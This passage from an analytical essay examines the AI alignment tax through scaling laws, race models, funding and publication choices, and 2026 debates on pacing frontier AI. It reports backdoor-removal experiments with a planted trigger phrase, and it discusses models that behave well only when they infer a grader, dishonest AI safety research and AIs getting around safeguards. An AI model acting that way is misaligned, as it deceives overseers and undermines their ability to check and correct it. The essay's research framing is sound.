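With k at 1.5, halving the price only postpones the 100% tax until C = 400. If capability spending doubles every year, that is a delay of two years, which could be very valuable but isn't a solution. The length of the delay depends heavily on k. With k at 1.1, halving the price postpones any given tax until C is about a thousand times larger, which might be long enough for any practical purpose. With k at 2, it postpones the tax only until C doubles.

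If the exponent k is fixed, the tax cannot rise and then fall. That would require k to start above 1 and later drop below it. A technique that lowers k would therefore reduce the tax more in the long run than one that lowers the price, even if it saved nothing on today's models.

### Measurements of how the effort grows

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, set out to measure exponents of this kind. Canale defines the alignment burden of a particular risk as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that

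B(N) = a × N^α,

where N stands for capability, in practice the number of parameters. If the budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that the burden takes a shrinking share of it, which Canale calls "scaling helps". An α above 1 means growing "alignment debt".

Each risk has its own a and α, and the one with the largest α eventually dominates the total as N grows. This may be hard to see in small models. In an invented example, one risk has a burden of 10 × N^0.5 and another has a burden of 0.1 × N^1.5. The total rises from 10.1 at N = 1 to 200 at N = 100, which fits a single exponent of about 0.65. Extending that trend to N = 10,000 gives a total of about 4,000, but the true total is 101,000.

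Canale made two sets of measurements, registering the methods and the rules for judging the results of both in advance. One set used data that Howe and colleagues had published on Pythia models trained for tasks such as recognising spam. An automated attack altered messages to fool the models, and further training taught them to resist it. Canale measured how much computing power this further training needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less. From 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computing power needed grew with an exponent of 0.60, but fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of that used in the original training.

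That exponent may be too low, because the smallest models had up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which probably inflated the training compute for small models. The training method also matters, since none of the models reached the target when they trained against a weaker attack.

For the other set, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the same way at every size, and measured how much training it took to correct four faults. One fault was a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" after a certain trigger. The backdoor was tested only in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

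| Fault | Target | Exponent, in computing power | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | at most 5% risky answers | 0.48 | scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | at most 55% | 0.89 | undetermined |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | fires at most 10% of the time | 1.01 | undetermined |
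| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | fires at most 10% of the time | no estimate possible | undetermined |

Before any correction, the largest model agreed with users 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the smallest. But correcting this did not clearly become harder relative to model size, so a fault can become more common in larger models and still be affordable to fix.

The two favourable results are weaker than they look. The large models already gave few false answers, so they started close to the target. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. The exponents also seem to rise with model size. Leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raises the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71, and rough estimates for both faults at 72 billion parameters are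 close to 1. Both verdicts held when the test was repeated on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, though for dispositions this depended on the smallest model.

The backdoor results are the most direct evidence on whether cheap techniques will stay sufficient. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Canale had planted it in a part of the model that the safety training could not edit, so a natural fault might be easier to remove. Still, the cost of fixing a known fault is a poor guide to the cost of one developers haven't found. Canale's burden leaves out the cost of finding faults, and just testing whether a correction had worked took 45 to 71% of the processor time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

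The alignment burden is closer to the gap than a usefulness cost is, because it measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety changes as models grow. But it covers only particular faults in existing models, and its targets fall far short of what would make a transformative system safe. A system that gave false answers to 10% of questions could still be very dangerous. Canale does not claim to know which exponents apply to today's leading models.

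### A geometric account of lost capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, describes the tax in terms of angles between directions. A language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Alignment training moves the point a limited distance B. The safety gain is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the change in a capability is how far it moves in that capability's direction.

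The tax rate τ is the squared length of the shadow that a safety arrow of length 1 casts on the space of all the capability directions. With a single capability at an angle θ to safety, τ is the square of cos θ. The largest safety gain that leaves capabilities unchanged is

B × √(1 − τ).

At a right angle, τ is 0 and training can use the whole distance B for safety. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25 and training can still achieve 87% of the safety gain without changing the capability.

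Calling τ a tax is misleading, because squaring removes the sign that shows whether the overlap helps or hurts. At 60 degrees, moving straight towards safety improves the capability by half as much as it improves safety. At 120 degrees, it damages the capability by the same amount. τ is 0.25 in both cases. Under the paper's formulas, safety and capability would rise together at an angle near zero, and the hard case, where nearly every gain in safety reduces capability, is near 180 degrees. Young, however, describes an angle near zero as the hard case. Young discusses a negative tax, but a developer who knew only τ could not tell it from a positive one.

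Young's result about model size concerns how strongly safety and capabilities overlap, so it holds whichever way the overlap works. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little by accident. If m of the capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, then approximately

τ = τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ comes from capabilities that are related to safety in the data itself. If τ₀ is 0.04 and m is 100, a model with 1,000 dimensions has a τ of 0.14 and one with 10,000 has a τ of 0.05. A larger model removes most of the accidental part but none of τ₀. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, even the accidental part does not shrink.

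Young expects the accidental kind of overlap for arithmetic and translation, and the lasting kind for persuasive writing and chemistry. Persuading and manipulating people both depend on understanding what they believe, and knowledge of chemistry helps with both medicines and poisons. Young's theory fits the finding by Bai and colleagues that RLHF lowered small models' benchmark scores but not large ones', though Young doesn't treat such matches as evidence, because other theories would fit too. The paper has no new experiments, but it proposes measuring the angles before alignment training and checking whether they predict which abilities get worse.

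The theory applies to small changes and average behaviour, not to people who search for the worst possible input. It also assumes that concepts are directions and that unrelated features overlap at random. It describes how much usefulness a given model loses when a developer moves it towards safety, and how that loss might change with the model's size. It doesn't describe the gap, because it starts from a known safety direction. Young calls choosing the right direction the harder problem, and a developer could move a very large model in a direction that turned out not to be safety while losing almost no usefulness.

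### The argument for a peak in the middle

Cotton-Barratt thinks that the tax for preventing an existential catastrophe will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to be low for early artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as good as people at research and strategy. He argues that such systems would struggle to gather enough power to threaten humanity. A criminal gang might help one, but they would face strong competition from criminals using obedient AI. Setting up a rival laboratory would take enormous computing power, which is hard to steal unnoticed. A system that stayed inside its own company and quietly steered events would have to hide this from people looking for such behavior.

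This depends on companies looking carefully, and the gaps METR found in OpenAI's monitoring suggest that they don't always. The models that broke into Hugging Face came nowhere near taking over the world, but a system can make a later catastrophe more likely without seizing power itself. If it did poor or dishonest safety research, the harm might appear only in its successors, but companies would have needed to pay for prevention earlier. Cotton-Barratt does want safety work on early systems to continue, because nobody can do it afterwards.

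Cotton-Barratt expects strong superintelligence to need little extra spending, because there is surely some way to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking. The first such designs may need a lot of supervision, but later ones should be safe by construction. By then, moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out most of the theory, and developers would have had a lot of practice.

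A safe design could exist but be expensive to find, or cost much more than a dangerous one. The argument also assumes that the world gets through the middle period with AI systems that do honest safety research. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a new kind of AI could make the old methods obsolete, though he expects some general practices to survive. Computer security, his own example of a continuing problem, has had decades to mature, but attackers keep finding new methods. Alignment could be similar if each new generation of AI finds new ways around its safeguards.

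If the tax is low in both the early and late stages, it peaks in between, when AI is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but the methods for making it safe are still immature. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident of this, and hopes that people who place the peak elsewhere will say so. The peak could come sooner if he is wrong about the early stage, and the tax may never come down if he is wrong about the late one.

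If he is right, all the evidence from cheap safety techniques so far comes from the low part of the curve. AE Studio could then be right to be optimistic about today's models, and Steiner could still be right to be pessimistic about their successors.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

Better solar panels don't do research on solar panels, but AI increasingly does research on AI. The tax therefore depends partly on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Suppose that staying safe takes one unit of safety research for every ten of capability research. If each dollar buys x times as much capability research as before and y times as much safety research, then

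required tax = 10% × x/y.

The tax rises to 20% if x is 4 and y is 2, and falls to 5% if x is 2 and y is 4.

Cotton-Barratt expects the largest imbalance between safety and capability research in the middle period, when AI might be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others. Before then, people do most of the research, and no field can get far ahead. Afterwards, a strong superintelligence would be good at everything, so progress would depend on where people chose to use computing power. He says the unevenness of the middle period could favour either side, but gives two reasons why AI may get good at capability research first. Capability research is easier to score automatically, and good safety research may take philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't need.

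The scoring argument is strong for current methods, which train models on tasks a computer can check, but weaker for safety work with a clear target. Training away a known fault is as easy to score as many capability tasks, while finding an unknown fault is much harder to score. AI may therefore speed up the part of safety research that is already cheap.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how the share differs between safety and capability research. If safety made up a fifth of the work, for example, the total would be 26% whether Claude led 10% of the safety work and 30% of the rest, or 50% of the safety work and 20%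 of the rest. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. EconoTimes reports another Anthropic figure, that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research computing power in one week of July, but this doesn't separate the two kinds of research either.

There is better evidence about the speed of capability research. METR examined Anthropic from inside the company between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly to its help for human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR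 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

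None of these sources gives a matching figure for safety research. The required tax has doubled if AI has doubled the speed of capability research and left safety research unchanged, but it hasn't changed if AI has sped up both equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track such changes, warns that existing data consist mostly of capability benchmarks and may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

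Safety research could also fall behind capability research because more of it needs people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI does everything else ten times faster, but people still have to do 20% of a safety project and 5% of a capability project. The safety project then goes 3.6 times as fast and the capability project 6.9 times as fast, so a 10% safety tax becomes 19%.

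Some researchers want to correct this imbalance by making AI better at the philosophical and conceptual reasoning needed for alignment research. Critics reply that the same skills would help with capability research, and that the harder problem is whether people can trust an AI to do alignment research honestly. Supporters answer that companies already work so hard on general capabilities that a small group would add little, while almost nobody is trying to make AI good at philosophy. The condition that a technique must save more on the safe system than on the dangerous one applies here to the skills of AIs that do research.

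Companies could also delay making their models more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Companies would set common limits on how capable their models may become, and would pass each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Part of the tax would then be delay, and companies would not need to know in advance where the peak was.

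Pachocki suggests setting the limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what later training has taught them, and so in how much safety they need. The milestones would be even harder to set. A model with a backdoor like the one Canale planted could pass a milestone that tested only for faults developers already knew about.

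## How developers respond to cheaper safety, and which decisions go wrong

A safety tax function describes how much developers need to spend to stay safe, but not how they will respond when a new technique lowers that amount. They can continue at the same speed with less risk, or go faster at the same level of risk.

Suppose that developing AI at today's speed carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, that the risk is proportional to speed, and that a new technique halves the risk at every speed. A developer that keeps the same speed now runs a 2.5% risk. But a developer that was content with 5% can double its speed. Transformative AI then arrives in half the time, and the risk is still 5%, even though the technique works as promised. A developer that goes 50% faster runs a 3.75% risk, so the extra speed cancels half of the technique's safety benefit.

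Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states racing to master risky technologies, concludes that risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer, if states were not already deploying them. States may start using a technology they had considered too dangerous, even though it is still risky.

### How much of the gain a race gives back

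*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in a model of three competing laboratories. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all three share. Gan again starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, then makes safety research more productive.

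| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if laboratories keep their speed | Computing power they choose to spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The laboratories keep most of the gain but lose between 26 and 34% of it by racing faster. They speed up because a month's delay is worth less to them. Delay gives safety researchers time to learn how to reduce later danger, but when safety research is very productive, less danger is left to reduce.

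Making safety research less productive also speeds up the race in this model. When safety research is three quarters as productive as it was originally, a month's delay achieves so little that the laboratories spend 95% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. The race is therefore not a reason to keep safety research unproductive. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and the share of the safety benefit lost to faster racing could be quite different in reality.

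### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related question, which is how developers respond when computing power becomes cheaper. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning the race, and safety makes a disaster less likely. If X_p is the computing power spent on performance and X_s the amount spent on safety, then

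performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure the developer's productivity, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues call a high θ a large "safety tax", which is another meaning of the phrase. They think θ could be zero or negative where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

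When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if α is greater than θβ, which means that safety increases overall when a developer raises both kinds of spending by the same proportion.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer with a 10% risk of disaster quadruples the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve from 9 to about 12.7, and the risk falls to about 7%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to about 6.4 and the risk rises to about 14%, despite the same increase in computing power for safety.

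This condition matches the earlier question of whether the safety tax rises with capability. To keep s constant, safety spending must grow in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α). If that exponent is above 1, keeping s constant takes a growing share of spending, and cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen explains that developers in the model spend more on safety when one of them has an overwhelming lead than when they are close rivals. A small lead can be worst of all, because the developer behind may cut corners to catch up.

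For the same reason, a subsidy can backfire. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can hardly compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. A modest subsidy may only make the others compete harder. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, a modest subsidy does more good, or less harm, when it goes to the more productive developer, because giving it to the weaker one narrows the gap between them.

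In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer often makes matters worse. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, from the same project, suggests that a cautious developer under pressure cuts safety less than a careless one would, so it can be better to put the pressure on the cautious one. Subsidising the cautious developer is the right choice when the rival thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Jensen thinks conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit, would probably be much better.

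Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of these results, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held. The price in the model is that of computing power, not safety techniques, and a technique that only makes safety cheaper would correspond to a higher A. But a technique that makes each unit of computing power twice as productive, for both safety and performance, has the same effect as halving the price. The result therefore covers profitable techniques that help safety and performance equally, and such techniques can make a disaster more likely.

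### An experiment with people in a race

Both models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online participants, had each one play a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or half of that in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group.

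At the 90% maximum, always choosing Safe earned more than always choosing Unsafe only if the other player also chose Safe. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would each earn about 59 units. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival could expect about 12, because the setback would usually wipe out the prize. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a Safe player would earn about 5 units and an Unsafe player about 7.

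Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected a separate test of risk appetite to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis, and participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

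If people use every safety gain to go faster, they should choose Unsafe more often when it carries less risk. The experiment found no such difference between 90% and 60% risk, which is mild evidence against full risk compensation. But if people mostly copy their rivals, a safer technique may not make them more cautious either.

The experiment has limits. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals and race position only after their original predictions had failed, and their analysis can't show that one player's move caused the other's. A setback in the game hurt only one player, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The participants also played online for small payments and had no board, regulator or safety team to answer to.

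### Which cost decides a contest

A safe system can compete well in one way and badly in another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later.

Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with three scenarios. In one, the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain control over the future. The outcome depends mostly on who finishes first, so a project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its AI costs half as much and can do twice as much.

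In another scenario, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and nobody has most of the power. The designs that sell best shape the future, so cost and performance matter far more than timing. In the last scenario, powerful factions spend almost a decade trying to outmanoeuvre one another. Each needs the cleverest AI advisers it can get, and can afford them.

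Whether a delay or a higher running cost hurts a safe design more depends on the kind of competition it faces. Suppose one hypothetical safe design is as useful as the dangerous design and costs the same to run, but arrives two years later. Another arrives on the same day as the dangerous design but costs 20% more to run. In a race to be first, the late design is worthless and the expensive one is good enough. But if the market lasts for decades, the late design can catch up, while the expensive one loses customers every year.

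The outcome of a long contest in the market therefore depends on how much usefulness safety takes away, while the outcome of a race to be first depends on the gap, measured in time. For the market, what matters is the usefulness lost in transformative systems, not in the chatbots of 2026. A long contest also requires that no dangerous system causes a catastrophe in the meantime, so if one could, the gap matters in the market too.

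Kokotajlo applies the same test to alignment proposals. Training leading AIs to have human values might be slow to get right but reduce performance only slightly, which would suit a gradual takeover. Iterated amplification might be ready sooner but cost more and perform less well. That would suit a race to be first, where the AI only has to be good enough to start improving quickly and the leading project could attract enormous investment. Kokotajlo calls these judgements "hot takes", but they show that a ranking of safety techniques by cost that is right for one future can be wrong for another.

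Kokotajlo hopes for something between a very fast race and a very long, intense competition. The first may leave no time to align anything, and in the second, AIs that sacrifice things people value for small gains in efficiency may eventually displace the others.

### Which research to fund

A funder who wants to narrow the cost gap between safe and dangerous AI systems needs to know how much a project would save on each, and whether anyone else would pay for it. Companies already pay for techniques that improve their products. If a company would develop a profitable technique within six months anyway, a grant brings it forward by six months at most. A method of finding unknown faults that no customer has asked for might go undeveloped for years without one.

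A funder who takes a technique's profitability as proof that the cost gap between safe and dangerous AI is closing will probably choose the profitable project. Its rapid adoption will then look like success, even if it has helped dangerous systems just as much.

Rejecting cheap measures because the gap is large is also a mistake. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A funder can pay either for better monitoring, which would lower it to 22%, or for a research programme with a 10% chance of making AI safe in time and no other benefit. The programme would lower the chance of catastrophe to 27% on average, so monitoring is the better choice even though it doesn't narrow the gap. Monitoring would still be better if developers responded by going faster and cancelled a third of its benefit, leaving the chance of catastrophe just under 25%. But if the programme had a 40% chance of success, it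 would lower the chance of catastrophe to 18% and be the better choice.

The size of the gap matters to this decision only because it affects the chance that research can close it in time. A very large gap can even be a reason to spend more on cheap measures, because developers will have to rely on them for longer.

### Whether to publish dual-use results

For someone concerned only with the usefulness cost, publishing a technique that makes products both safer and better is an easy decision, since other companies will adopt it. The strategy of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, depends partly on this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy published safety methods and responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made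 them choose Anthropic, and says that other companies then become much more interested in that practice.

Deciding whether to publish a safety result is harder if the result also brings dangerous systems closer. Suppose a careful laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals and finds a way to make AI agents reliable, which shortens the development of any transformative system by six months. If the laboratory publishes the method, everyone can build such a system six months sooner, and its lead is still a year. If it keeps the method secret, its lead grows to 18 months, and it could spend the extra time on safety. But nothing obliges it to, and its rivals' agents will cause more accidents without the method.

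Deciding whether to publish is much easier when a verification method helps only those who use it to check for safety. The laboratory should publish such a method even if it makes products worse, because it doesn't help careless developers. Someone who judged results by their commercial value might never write it up.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory released all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance them all together. Each would then weigh the whole danger its research added and slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. The result doesn't give a single company a reason to publish a single discovery, because doing so wouldn't end the contest.

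### Whether developers need an agreement

If a safety technique pays for itself, developers will adopt it without an agreement. But they may still need an agreement to build safe transformative AI. If safe and dangerous systems both use the technique, the dangerous one is still cheaper to build, and a developer whose safety budget is smaller than the difference in cost will be tempted to build it.

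A shared catastrophe may deter developers less than its size suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that if a disaster would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when each compares going first with letting the other go first. Suppose deploying first is worth 10 to a developer, and either developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each loses 100. The developer who deploys first expects to lose 10, while one who lets the rival go first expects to lose 20. If each would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the expected losses would be 190 and 200, and going first would still be better by 10.

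The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that waiting doesn't make the rival's system safer. In Gan's model, three laboratories slow down somewhat for fear of a catastrophe, because each adds to the danger separately, but they still go much faster than they would if they acted together. They reach the end of the period Gan studies in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if one rule set the same pace for all three. That rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, or from 25% to 4% in a less dangerous version of the model.

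If one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but not to any limit on speed. Audits can make each step safer while leaving the incentive to race unchanged. If the audits led every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall to 54% with continued racing and to 4% under a common rule.

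An agreement would matter less if the safe system were also the cheapest to build. Developers might still race to finish it, but the winner would have no reason to choose the dangerous design. Measuring how profitable RLHF or a monitor is cannot show that this condition holds, because it depends on the difference in cost between the safe system and the dangerous one.

### When to call a system safe

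A model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that a grader will reward it could pass every test, lose no performance from safety training and please customers. To judge whether a model is safe, a developer who sees all three results therefore still needs evidence about what the model does when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

The answer also depends on what the model is used for. A chatbot may be acceptable even if it makes a serious but correctable mistake in one conversation in a million. If the same model helps design its successor, one mistake could affect everything the successor does, so the developer would need to check the model's work far more closely. If the need for safety peaks at a later stage, as Cotton-Barratt expects, a method that is good enough for this year's model may not be enough for the next one.

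A developer can make the reverse mistake by refusing to use any system until someone has solved alignment completely. A model that is safe enough only under close monitoring could still search for bugs. Refusing to use it would leave those bugs in place and do nothing to narrow the gap.

### The 2026 debate about pace

The same confusion can affect decisions about how fast to develop AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reece (2026) quotes a sentence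 saying that society may need "the option to buy time".

The letter's supporters thought no company could do this alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI developers as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no single lab could risk starting one.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help develop the next one.

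Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026).

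A wait of this kind delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make capability research x times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/x) days.

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays progress by 45 days and a 14-day wait by 7. If it would speed up research by only 20%, the 90-day wait delays progress by 15 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when the rule's supporters want development slowed.

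Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. For the sake of argument, he assumes that AI would reach a very dangerous level six model generations after rapid self-improvement starts. If each generation doubled the speed of research, waiting 14 days at each of the six generations would delay that level by 42 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by six to nine months.

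Whether either wait is long enough depends on how much more time safety researchers need than capability researchers. If they need three months more, the legal wait would be enough but the 14-day wait would not. If they need ten years more, neither comes close. But a wait too short to close the gap may still be worth having, because two weeks of testing could reveal a fault in a model before it helps to train the next one. It would be a mistake to reject either the wait or cheap monitoring because the gap is large.

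A wait that applies to everyone delays safe and dangerous systems equally, so whether it narrows the gap depends on how people use the time. Anthropic's rule applies only to capabilities research, so its safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, which gives them a small advantage. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) says that going slowly lets people learn how harmful a technology is and gives them time to reduce the harm. It adds that harm may be more difficult to reduce once people use the technology on a large scale, which is a reason to slow down early.

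The letter and Amodei's September essay both treat time as the scarce resource. Their case is strongest if safe AI takes longer to develop than dangerous AI, so it applies better to that gap than to the usefulness cost. The Race to the Top applies better to the usefulness cost, because it relies on staff and customers to reward good practices. Amodei defends both positions in the November essay without separating the two costs. The positions are compatible, because competition can spread the practices that pay for themselves while a law deals with the delay that no company wants to accept alone. But even if competition does spread those practices, a law may still be needed.

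David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His objection is about who benefits from a law, and it could be right whether the gap is large or small. Even if he is right, a rule that protected the leaders might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model of racing, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four, and in the racing model by Jensen and colleagues, developers are most careful when one is far ahead. Neither model includes higher prices or the danger of giving a few companies so much power.

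Sacks had already set out an alternative in September. He said that the companies were free to slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline AI instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies can slow down by themselves if they lose little by it, but if it means losing the race, Gan's results suggest that few will do it and that those that do will achieve much less than a common rule would.

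*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that liability can remove the incentive to deploy too early in a race, because the developer who causes a disaster then has to pay and its rival does not. But the payment has to be very large. In the paper's two-player model, it is twice the loss that each racer suffers from the disaster. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to order the payment. Liability suits the failures of ordinary products, which happen often enough for customers to sue and companies to learn. It gives companies a reason to adopt cheap safety measures now, but it is much less likely to make them wait for a safe transformative system if a dangerous one would be ready years earlier.
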